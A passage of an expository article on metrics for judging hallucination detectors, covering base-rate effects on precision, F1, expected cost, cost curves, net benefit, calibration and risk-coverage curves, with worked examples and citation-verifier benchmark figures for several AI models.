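| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 5.7 | 10.4% |
| DOI check | 0.218 | 0.043 | 5.1 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.500 | 0.100 | 5.0 | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.614 | 0.146 | 4.2 | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.767 | 0.228 | 3.4 | 6.4% |
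| Mistral Large | 0.716 | 0.250 | 2.9 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 2.0 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.860 | 0.533 | 1.6 | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.860 | 0.551 | 1.6 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.896 | 0.623 | 1.4 | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 1.3 | 2.6% |

Recall varies by a factor of about four and FPR by a factor of 16, which is why Kim and colleagues treat FPR as the main obstacle to deployment. With GPT-5.1, 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. Several smaller open-weight models did worse, flagging more than 95% of the references, so their recall was high but their flags carried almost no information. FPR alone doesn't determine the ranking, though. The DOI check has the lowest FPR but ranks only fourth because its recall is so low.

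Kim and colleagues leave bibtex-updater, the tool they developed alongside the benchmark, out of the ranking. It had a recall of 0.820 and a false-positive rate of 0.051, which gives a precision of about 25%. They regard that as an upper bound.

The precision figures are rough estimates. The set has only about 500 genuine references, so sampling error alone could put Gemini 2.5 Pro's true FPR anywhere from about 3.5% to 7.3%. Even with recall held at 0.476, its precision could therefore range from about 12% to 22%.

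The assumed base rate matters more. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found fabricated references in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. A paper typically has dozens of references, so the share of references that were fabricated must have been far lower. The share may have been higher in rejected submissions, but the assumed 2% could easily be too high. Claude Opus 4.7's precision falls to 2.9% at a base rate of 0.5% and rises to 71.6% at 30%.

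### When recall should come first

Kim and colleagues say that whether to prefer the verifier with the lowest FPR depends on the base rate, the cost ratio and how many flags reviewers have time to check. For a conference with few hallucinated references and few people to examine them, they would rank verifiers by FPR, provided recall is high enough to be useful. They would put recall first when hallucinations are common (as they might be when authors check a draft before submission), when a fabricated reference in print would do far more harm than an extra flag, or when later human review will remove the false alarms.

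One of their suggestions for these situations, DeepSeek-V3.2, is hard to defend on their own figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had slightly higher recall in the September run and flagged only 16% of genuine references, compared with 70% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A reviewer using DeepSeek-V3.2 would have to check 71% of all references to find 91% of the hallucinated ones, while checking the same number at random would find 71% on average.

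Giving a model access to databases is a better way to raise recall, but it adds many false alarms. Among 10,000 references, 200 of them hallucinated, GPT-5.1 with database access would catch about 10 more hallucinations than Claude Sonnet 4.6 without it, but would raise about 3,100 more false alarms. A two-stage system that sends a model only the references its first stage can't settle avoids most of these extra false alarms.

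### Precision carried over from other data

Hallucination benchmarks often contain a far higher proportion of hallucinations than users will meet, so precision measured on them can be badly misleading. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured this kind of error in finance, using a detector that scanned the prices of futures on the S&P 500 share index for sudden moves that might mark an economic announcement. They could check every detection against official calendars, which show when the announcements happened.

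The same detector was run on three sets of dates. Every date in the first set had a Federal Reserve announcement, and the detector's precision was 100%. In the second set, 82% of the dates had an employment report, and precision was 91%. The third set was made up of the working days on which inflation figures might appear. Only 10.5% of those dates had an announcement, and precision was 18.3%, with 487 of the 596 detections false. Averaging the first two results would have predicted a precision of 95.5% on the third set.

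The first two sets could hardly have revealed that the detector flagged about a third of the dates on which nothing had happened. A false alarm is possible only on a date without an announcement, and the first set had none of these while the second had 36. When nearly all the test cases are positive, even a detector with a high false-positive rate will have high precision.

The formula predicted a precision of 0.177 on the third set, close to the measured 0.183. A close match was more likely because Huang and colleagues used that set's own base rate and recall, and took only the FPR from elsewhere. Recall changed between sets, falling from 0.90 on the first to about 0.66 on the third. The study confirms that precision can't be transferred between settings with different base rates, but it gives less support to the idea that recall and FPR can always be transferred.

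### F1 and its weights

Many papers avoid choosing a limit by reporting F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R) = 2 × catches ÷ (2 × catches + false alarms + misses).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a detector can't get a high F1 by excelling at only one of them. But precision changes with the base rate, so F1 does too, and this can reverse a ranking. On a test where half the outputs are hallucinated, Detector B has an F1 of 0.878 and Detector A has 0.645. At a base rate of 2%, A has 0.253 and B has 0.195. Their scores are equal at a base rate of about 7%. A developer who picked B for its F1 on a balanced benchmark could therefore be picking the detector with the lower F1 in use.

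F1 can also reward flagging everything. That strategy has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π ÷ (1 + π). On the balanced test this is 0.667, which is higher than A's F1.

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a classifier on general text and applied it to 106 biomedical claims from SciFact, counting a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it. The classifier flagged nearly all the claims and had an F1 of 0.517. The same kind of classifier trained on biomedical claims had a lower F1 (0.488) but a higher AUROC (0.582 against 0.515) and higher accuracy (0.604 against 0.349). If 37 of the claims were hallucinated, flagging all 106 would give exactly the same F1 and accuracy as the general-text classifier.

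Fβ, a more general version, lets the tester give recall more or less weight:

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR ÷ (β²P + R).

Setting β to 2 treats recall as twice as important as precision, and setting it to 0.5 does the reverse. At a base rate of 2%, B scores slightly higher than A on F2 (0.367 against 0.360), but A scores higher on F0.5 (0.195 against 0.132). Which detector ranks higher here depends on the tester's choice of β, much as it would depend on the choice of an FPR limit.

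Hand's criticism of AUROC also applies to F1, because F1 weighs misses against false alarms differently for different detectors. Flagging one more output raises F1 only if the probability that the output is hallucinated exceeds half the current F1. For a detector with an F1 of 0.253, that threshold is about 13%, or about seven false alarms per hallucination caught. For a detector with an F1 of 0.878, it is about 44%, or about 1.3 false alarms per hallucination caught.

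### The judgement behind the limit

A fixed FPR has a similar weakness, since choosing the limit involves an unstated judgement about costs. Suppose A and B in the worked example are two thresholds of a single detector. Moving from A to B catches 80 more hallucinations but adds 980 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if one miss costs more than 12.25 false alarms. A limit of 5% rules out the move, so an operator who sets that limit is acting as if a miss costs less than 12.25 false alarms.

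The relative cost of a miss implied by the limit also depends on the base rate. If 20% of the answers were hallucinated, moving from A to B would catch 800 more hallucinations and raise 800 more false alarms. The same 5% limit would rule out the move even if a miss cost twice as much as a false alarm. The harm of a wrong drug dose would be unchanged, but the value the limit implies for it would be less than a tenth of what it was before.

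Defenders of a false-alarm limit can reply that people find it easier to agree on a limit than on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A hospital committee may never settle how many wasted checks it would accept to catch one wrong dose, but it can find out how many checks its pharmacists have time for. Zeng and colleagues' procedure reflects this by including a target FPR among its standard settings and offering a cost-based threshold as an option when someone has specified the costs. An operator can also monitor a detector against the limit without labelling every output. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so if a detector flags 5.9% of all outputs and at most 2% are hallucinated, its FPR can't be higher than about 6%.

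This is a good practical argument, but it supports a limit on flags more directly than a limit on FPR. If reviewers can check 600 of every 10,000 answers, they can handle A's 590 flags at a base rate of 2%, but not B's 1,650. If the base rate rose to 20%, A would flag 1,400 answers at the same FPR of 5%. The detector would still meet its FPR limit, but reviewers could check only 600 of those flags, and more than two thirds of the rest would be real hallucinations.

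## The case for judging detectors by expected cost

Evaluators who set a limit on false alarms make a judgement about how much worse a miss is, without having to state it. Those who favour expected cost want it stated. They assign a cost to each miss and each false alarm, add up the expected costs for each detector, and prefer the detector with the lowest total. The costs don't have to be in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness.

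### Adding up the errors

The average cost per output is

expected cost = base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × FPR × cost of a false alarm,

where the miss rate is 1 minus recall. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, start from the same formula, which treats correct decisions as free. Doubling both costs doubles every detector's total without changing their order, so only the cost ratio affects the choice. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost k. Over the 10,000 answers of the worked example, Detector A costs 100k + 490 and Detector B costs 20k + 1,470. Flagging nothing costs 200k, and flagging everything costs 9,800.

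| Cost ratio (k) | Flag nothing | Detector A | Detector B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 590 | 1,490 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,490 | 1,670 | 9,800 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 5,490 | 2,470 | 9,800 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 50,490 | 11,470 | 9,800 |

A different option is cheapest in each row. B becomes cheaper than A when the ratio passes 12.25, as before. Below 4.9, even A's flags cost more than they save, so flagging nothing is cheapest. Above about 416, the 20 hallucinations that B still misses are so expensive that it is cheapest to have people check every answer.

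For any two detectors, the break-even ratio is

(difference in FPR ÷ difference in recall) × (1 − π) ÷ π,

where π is the base rate. For A and B this is 0.25 × 49. If only 1% of answers were hallucinated, the break-even ratio would rise to 24.75.

### The threshold that minimises cost

The same reasoning gives the best threshold for a detector whose scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose an output has a probability p of being hallucinated. Passing it has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The detector should therefore flag the output whenever

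p ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 ÷ (1 + k).

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if it costs 99 times as much, the threshold is 1%. A detector can therefore be right to flag an answer that is probably correct, just as the bank in Elkan's example can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a correct probability already reflects it.

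In Elkan's own version, correct decisions can also have costs, such as the time someone spends confirming a true flag. The formula then replaces the cost of a false alarm with the extra cost of flagging a correct output rather than passing it, and the cost of a miss with the extra cost of passing a hallucinated output rather than flagging it. The four costs therefore still reduce to a single threshold.

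Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A cost table published with a set of German loan applications assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the customer is, while a default loses 5 and a repaid loan gains 1. If the bank has one customer for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome, it ends up 4 worse off. If it instead lends to four customers who all repay, it ends up 4 better off. The difference is 8, but under the table's costs it is only 6.

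The bank's best decisions are the same under either accounting, because the wrong decision still costs 5 more than the right one for a bad customer and 1 more for a good one. But the mistake would mislead someone forecasting the bank's losses. Similarly, an operator can treat correct decisions as free and still rank detectors properly on the same outputs, provided the two costs measure the extra harm of each error. The operator couldn't use the resulting totals to set a budget.

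### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte object to any single-number summary because it doesn't show when one classifier is better than another. Their alternative is a graph on which the horizontal axis combines the base rate and the cost ratio:

x = πk ÷ (πk + 1 − π).

The horizontal axis is the share of the cost that would come from misses if a detector got every output wrong. The vertical axis is the detector's expected cost as a fraction of that worst case. A detector with one operating point appears as a straight line from its FPR on the left to its miss rate on the right.

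Detector A's line rises from 0.05 to 0.50, and B's falls from 0.15 to 0.10. They cross at x = 0.2, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 12.25 at a base rate of 2%, or to equal costs at a base rate of 20%. The diagonal rising from 0 to 1 represents flagging nothing, and the diagonal falling from 1 to 0 represents flagging everything. A detector is worth using only where its line lies below both diagonals.

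The lowest line at each point shows which detector to use there, and many detectors never have the lowest line. Kim and colleagues ranked 13 citation verifiers. If their recall and FPR stay as measured in the May and September 2026 runs, the verifier with the lowest expected cost is always Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, whatever the cost ratio and base rate. At a base rate of 2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the lowest-cost choice when missing a fabricated reference costs about 5 to 12 times as much as a false alarm. From 12 to nearly 500 times, the lowest-cost choice is one of the Claude models, and above that, checking every reference costs less. The boundary between the two Claude models is at about 34, but their error rates are so close that a new sample of references could easily move it.

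Researchers who report only a table of costs can overlook the diagonals, which show the cost of giving every case the same label. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a 1999 comparison of learning methods that had used cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. On a set of sonar readings, the classifiers they trained by rebalancing the data did worse at ratios of 5 and 10 than giving every case the same label, so ranking those classifiers at these ratios was pointless.

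A cost curve shows cost as a fraction of the worst case, so an operator can't use it to find the total cost of a detector's errors. Costs of 2 and 1 for the two kinds of error produce the same curve as costs of 20 and 10.

### Net benefit and decision curves

In medicine, *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) uses expected cost without asking anyone to specify the cost of an error. The method starts from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. The paper's test case was whether prostate cancer had spread to the seminal vesicles, the glands next to the prostate. As *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains, surgeons must decide whether to remove these glands before they can know if the cancer has reached them. Removing the glands can cause lasting incontinence, and leaving them can allow the cancer to return.

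An evaluator can infer the cost ratio of misses to false alarms by asking how many cases someone would check to find one real problem. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. This is a risk threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital could similarly ask its pharmacists how many flagged answers they would check to find one wrong dose.

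Net benefit uses that ratio to convert false alarms into catches:

net benefit = (catches − false alarms ÷ k) ÷ number of outputs.

Net benefit equals the base rate minus the expected cost divided by k, where a miss costs k and a false alarm costs 1. At any cost ratio, the detector with the highest net benefit therefore has the lowest expected cost. The table gives the net benefit for the 10,000 answers in the worked example, measured in caught hallucinations. A detector that flags nothing always has a net benefit of 0.

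| Threshold probability | Cost ratio | Detector A | Detector B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | −22.5 | −187.5 | −2,250.0 |
| 10% | 9 | 45.6 | 16.7 | −888.9 |
| 5% | 19 | 74.2 | 102.6 | −315.8 |
| 1% | 99 | 95.1 | 165.2 | 101.0 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 99.0 | 177.1 | 180.4 |

At a threshold of 5%, running B is worth as much as catching about 103 hallucinations with no false alarms. If the system already sends every answer for checking, an operator may prefer to count the checks saved. At a cost ratio of 99, replacing those checks with B is worth as much as eliminating 6,350 needless checks without missing any hallucinations.

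A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. Readers look for the highest line over the thresholds that a reasonable person might hold. For A and B, the highest line changes at the same break-even points as before, which correspond to thresholds of 16.9%, 7.5% and 0.24%. The first threshold equals A's precision, so A is worth running only if people would check an answer with a 16.9% chance of being wrong.

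If a detector gives graded probabilities, moving along the curve changes both the weight on false alarms and which outputs the detector flags. A and B make fixed decisions, so only the weight changes. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* treats a positive result from such a yes-or-no test as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0.

Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical study of men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. One test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 3 detected cancers per 100 men, while biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero. A prediction model with an AUROC of 0.79 does better than both, except at thresholds below 2 or 3%, where biopsying everyone is best. The curve stops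 at a threshold of 20% because the authors think nobody could reasonably require a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

They also argue that statistical significance should not decide between options. A commuter in a hurry should take a bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, even if the difference isn't significant. By that reasoning, a conference with a cost ratio of 50 should pick Claude Sonnet 4.6 over Claude Opus 4.7 despite the tiny gap between them, if both cost the same to run. A confidence interval would help it decide whether to test more references first.

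### When the cost ratio is only a range

Few people could say exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, but many could rule out some answers. A hospital that is sure the ratio lies between 20 and 100 should choose B and needn't narrow the ratio further, because no break-even point falls inside that range.

A range of 8 to 20 makes the choice harder because it includes 12.25, the ratio at which A and B cost the same. At a ratio of 8, B costs 340 units more than A (1,630 against 1,290), while at 20, A costs 620 more than B (2,490 against 1,870). An operator who wants to limit the largest possible excess cost would pick B.

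The result of averaging over the range can depend on how the range is expressed. If a false alarm always costs 1 and every miss cost from 8 to 20 is equally likely, the average ratio is 14 and B has the lower expected cost. If a miss always costs 1 and every false-alarm cost from 1/20 to 1/8 is equally likely, the average false alarm costs 0.0875, which is the same as a ratio of 11.4, and A has the lower expected cost. When a range includes a break-even point, the evaluator should therefore report where it falls and not just an average.

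Flores and colleagues have worked out the averaging approach in the most detail. They match metrics to decisions based on whether users know their threshold in advance, and whether users decide on each output separately or can act on only a fixed number of flags, K.

| | Separate decisions | Fixed number of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | Net benefit, or accuracy if both errors cost the same | Precision or recall among the K highest scores |
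| Threshold uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, AUPRC |

If staff will check exactly K outputs, the cost ratio doesn't affect which detector is best. Each extra catch replaces a false alarm and removes a miss, so the detector with the most catches has the lowest cost at any ratio. Flores and colleagues think most real decisions are made separately, with uncertain thresholds. In their survey of conference papers, however, the Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML, a machine-learning conference. More than half of the ICML papers that tested classifiers used accuracy.

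The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a detector gives and the truth, counted as 1 for a hallucinated output and 0 for a correct one. Let t be a false alarm's share of the combined cost of the two errors, which is also the best threshold. The Brier score is twice the detector's average cost over all values of t from 0 to 1. For example, if a detector gives a correct output a score of 0.3, every user whose t is 0.3 or less will wrongly flag it, at a cost of t. Averaged over all values of t, the cost is 0.3² ÷ 2 = 0.045, half the squared error. The same relation holds for hallucinated outputs. The main text of Flores and colleagues leaves out the factor of two, which their appendix includes, but this doesn't affect rankings.

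Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). It is also an average cost, but it gives more weight to extreme cost ratios, so it penalises a detector heavily for being confident and wrong.

The ordinary Brier score is weak because it includes many cost ratios no user would hold. Half of its weight falls on users for whom a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only a tenth on users for whom a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers rejected it for clinical use on these grounds in 2017. In reply, Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. They move any score outside the range to the nearer end, calculate the squared error, subtract the error that perfect predictions would have after the same adjustment, and divide by b − a.

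They tested this bounded score on a simulation from the 2017 critique, in which a fifth of patients have the disease. The table shows some of the results. Lower Brier scores and higher net benefits are better.

| | AUROC | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score, 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
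| Highly specific test | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Model that severely underestimates risk | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Treat everyone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Treat nobody | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks the highly specific test first and the highly sensitive one below the option of treating nobody. But for someone who would act on a 5% risk, the sensitive test is the best option in the table, and the bounded score ranks it first.

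A similar reversal occurred with real data. Experts disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before she takes the preventive drug tamoxifen, with proposals ranging from 1.66% to 3%. These thresholds imply that missing a future cancer is between about 32 and 59 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. Flores and colleagues compared four models. The one tuned for a 2% threshold had by far the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three) but the best bounded score over the disputed range (0.000545, against 0.000662).

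Someone still has to justify the range. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* evaluates net benefit at thresholds from 5% to 20%. The stated reasons are that these thresholds are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5% but below the point at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. The upper limit is a judgement about harm, but the lower one is based only on the bleeding rate, and a minor precaution against a dangerous bleed could be worthwhile even at a 2% risk.

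### Why calibration matters

A threshold of 10% minimises cost only if about 10% of the outputs with a score of 0.10 are hallucinated. AUROC doesn't measure this kind of calibration. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 10 leaves AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told 4% and might refuse a biopsy. In the simulation above, the model that severely underestimates risk has the same AUROC as the well-calibrated one but little more than half its net benefit at a threshold of 5%.

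Sometimes one model ranks cases better and another is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* cites a comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer, where the model with the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. A clinic can use net benefit to choose between the models when AUROC and calibration don't settle the choice, because net benefit counts the errors that result when doctors act on the predicted probabilities.

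A poorly calibrated detector can still be useful. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but still rank cases in roughly the right order. He recommends trying different thresholds on labelled data and using whichever works best for the intended cost ratio. This suits detectors whose scores aren't probabilities, such as those based on semantic entropy.

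A detector calibrated on a benchmark will also overestimate the probability of hallucination wherever hallucinations are rarer. Elkan derives a correction that is simplest to state in odds. The corrected odds equal the odds from the detector's score times the odds of a hallucination in use, divided by the odds of one on the benchmark. Suppose half of the benchmark's outputs are hallucinated and the detector gives an answer a score of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of answers are hallucinated in use, the corrected odds are 4 ÷ 49 and the probability is 7.5%. A user with a threshold of 10% should therefore let the answer through. To make the same decisions from uncorrected scores, that user would need a threshold of about 84%. The correction assumes that hallucinated outputs in use resemble the benchmark's hallucinated outputs, and that correct outputs in use resemble its correct ones.

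Researchers often measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups outputs with similar scores, finds the gap between the average score and the share of hallucinations in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. ECE doesn't measure cost, and a useless detector can have a perfect ECE. If 2% of answers are hallucinated, a detector that gives every answer a score of 0.02 has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish the hallucinated answers from the rest.

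ECE also gives a gap between the score and the actual hallucination rate the same weight whether or not it changes a decision. Suppose a miss costs as much as nine false alarms, so the best threshold is a 10% probability of hallucination. If a detector gives 1,000 outputs a score of 0.90 and 60% of them are hallucinated, the gap is 0.30, but flagging them is still the right decision. If it gives another 1,000 outputs a score of 0.08 and 12% of them are hallucinated, the gap is only 0.04, but none of them are flagged. The 120 misses cost as much as 1,080 false alarms, whereas flagging the whole group would have caused 880.

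Flores and colleagues add that a tester has no meaningful way to combine AUROC and ECE into one verdict. Log loss and the Brier score each reflect both ranking and calibration, and a tester can split either score into a ranking part and a calibration part. In the breast cancer data, the standard version of the tuned model ranked patients slightly worse than two simpler models but was much better calibrated, and its log loss was slightly lower than theirs.

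### When some errors cost more than others

The calculations so far assume that every miss costs the same, but a wrong drug dose is more likely to kill someone than a wrong opening time. The remedy is to add up the costs of the particular outputs the detector gets wrong instead of multiplying the number of misses by an average cost.

The difference can change the choice between A and B. Suppose that 20 of the 200 false answers concern doses, and that missing one of these costs as much as 100 false alarms, while missing any of the other 180 costs as much as 2. The average miss then costs 11.8, just below the break-even ratio of 12.25, so A appears to have a slightly lower total cost (1,670 against 1,706). But if A catches only 5 of the 20 dose errors and B catches 18, A's total cost is 2,160 and B's is still 1,706. An average cost is safe to use only if a detector's chance of missing an error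 is unrelated to the harm the error would cause.

The best threshold also varies between outputs, and is about 1% for an answer about a dose and 33% for the others. In Elkan's banking example, a bank loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% when it approves a genuine one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

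A chatbot's operator has to guess what is at stake in each answer, whereas a bank knows the size of each payment. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, describes work with Bianca Zadrozny in which a system must learn to estimate both the cost of an error and its probability. Roughly dividing questions into high-stakes and low-stakes groups would capture part of the benefit of estimating the cost for each answer, but a high-stakes question placed in the low-stakes group would get the wrong threshold.

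### Are the costs just made up?

Critics object that expected cost depends on costs and benefits that nobody knows. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* uses net benefit but states that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes their ratio as typically subjective and different for each clinician and patient. If someone guessed the costs, an expected cost of $1.32 per answer is no more reliable than the guess, even though it looks like a measurement.

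Defenders of expected cost reply that evaluators can't avoid a cost ratio by choosing another metric, because accuracy, F1, AUROC and a false-alarm limit each imply a ratio or a range of ratios. Vickers and colleagues similarly argue that without a threshold for deciding whether a 40% risk is high or low, nobody can use the prediction to make a decision, so there is no reason to evaluate it.

Some ratio is unavoidable, but that doesn't make anyone's estimate of it accurate. A committee that estimates 12 will choose A and one that estimates 13 will choose B, though neither could defend its number against the other's. It is better to publish the break-even ratio, which depends only on the error rates and the base rate. The committee then only has to decide whether missing a false answer is worse than about a dozen false alarms, and people may well agree on that even if they would never agree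 on an exact ratio.

The break-even ratio is also uncertain, and the base rate may contribute more to that uncertainty than people expect. On Kim and colleagues' figures, Claude Opus 4.7 has a lower expected cost than Gemini 2.5 Pro above a ratio of about 12 if 2% of references are fabricated, but only above about 48 if 0.5% are. A conference that puts the cost ratio between 15 and 40 therefore needs to find out what share of its references are fabricated to choose between them, but doesn't need a better estimate of the harm.

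## The case for judging the answers that remain after abstention

Many systems withhold an answer when the detector flags it. Users see the remaining answers, some of which are false. They also notice when they get no answer, but they can't see whether the flag was a catch or a false alarm. Evaluators who start from this experience report two figures: coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are false.

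The table applies them to the 10,000 answers of the worked example.

| | Nothing withheld | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 10,000 | 9,410 | 8,350 |
| False answers among them | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Correct answers withheld | 0 | 490 | 1,470 |
| Coverage | 100% | 94.1% | 83.5% |
| Selective risk | 2.00% | 1.06% | 0.24% |

Withholding answers at random would leave the selective risk at 2%, so the whole drop is due to the detectors. A hospital that tolerates one false answer in 100 can use only detector B. If it tolerates 1.5 in 100, it can use either detector, and A lets more answers through.

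### What an abstention costs

How much coverage to give up depends on how bad it is to get no answer. Chow (1957) studied this trade-off for machines that read printed characters, assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In the usual form of Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, an abstention has a penalty of c and a correct answer has none. An answer with probability p of being wrong has an average penalty of p, so the system should abstain when p is at least c. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as no answer, c is 0.05, and the system should withhold any answer with at least a 5% chance of being wrong.

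The cost tables for A and B assigned no penalty to withholding a false answer. Chow's rule penalizes it because the user still gets no answer. Switching from A to B withholds 1,060 more answers and stops 80 more false ones, so B is the better choice if a wrong answer is worse than 13.25 abstentions. The break-even point was 12.25 when only the correct answers withheld were counted.

On yes-or-no questions, a system can also reverse an answer that is almost certainly wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c at 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. It doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because both are above 80%.

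Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), derives the error rate from how rejections vary with the threshold. Suppose lowering the threshold from 10% to 9% withholds 200 more answers. Each had a 9–10% chance of being wrong, so this removes about 19 errors. An operator could add up such steps to estimate selective risk without labelling any answers, but only if the detector's probabilities are accurate.

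The probabilities that Chow's rule relies on are seldom known exactly, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when these probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

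An operator who can't assign a cost to an abstention can set a limit instead. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends capping abstentions when the bottleneck is how fast people can process the withheld cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best strategies for maximizing coverage without exceeding a set selective risk, and for minimizing selective risk without falling below a set coverage.

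### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Detectors C and D scored the same six outputs and both had an AUROC of 0.67, but their curves are very different. The table shows the selective risk when the system gives only the least suspicious answer, then the two least suspicious, and so on.

| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
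|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Detector D | 0% | 0% | 33% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

Detector C gave its lowest score to a hallucinated output, so any threshold that withholds that output also withholds all the others. Detector D suits a system that answers a third of its questions, and C one that answers two thirds.

Risk-coverage curves add less information to ROC curves than they seem to. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that if two systems are equally accurate, one has the better risk-coverage curve throughout if and only if it has the better ROC curve throughout. Detectors that score the same answers meet this condition, so if one plot shows a clear winner, the other shows the same one.

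The two plots can disagree when the answers themselves differ. Ding, Liu and colleagues took an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 test images and turned its 300 least confident correct predictions into errors. Its AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the new errors were easy to spot, although the altered classifier was no better at any threshold. A language model could likewise raise its detector's AUROC by producing more hallucinations that are easy to detect.

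### AURC and AUGRC

Ding, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the average selective risk across all coverage levels. A lower AURC is better, and in their test the altered classifier scored worse than the original. Averaging the rows of the table gives 0.50 for C and 0.32 for D.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC can improve when a system gets worse. If the second and third least suspicious outputs in D's ranking swap places, D orders five of the nine pairs correctly and its AUROC falls to 0.56. Its AURC is then 0.41, still better than C's 0.50, even though C ranks the outputs better overall.

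AURC gives more weight to errors that the system rates as safer. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives this weight as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs that the system rates as no safer than the one in question. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one rated safer than 99% of outputs has a weight of 4.6.

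This matters a lot when labels are unreliable. Traub and colleagues compared two scoring methods on a standard set of small images, and AURC gave the better score to the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking. The better method made 446 errors, but a handful of confident ones decided the result, and the images involved in those few were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Hallucination labels are often no more reliable, so a detector could be penalised heavily for correctly passing a true answer that the labeller had marked false.

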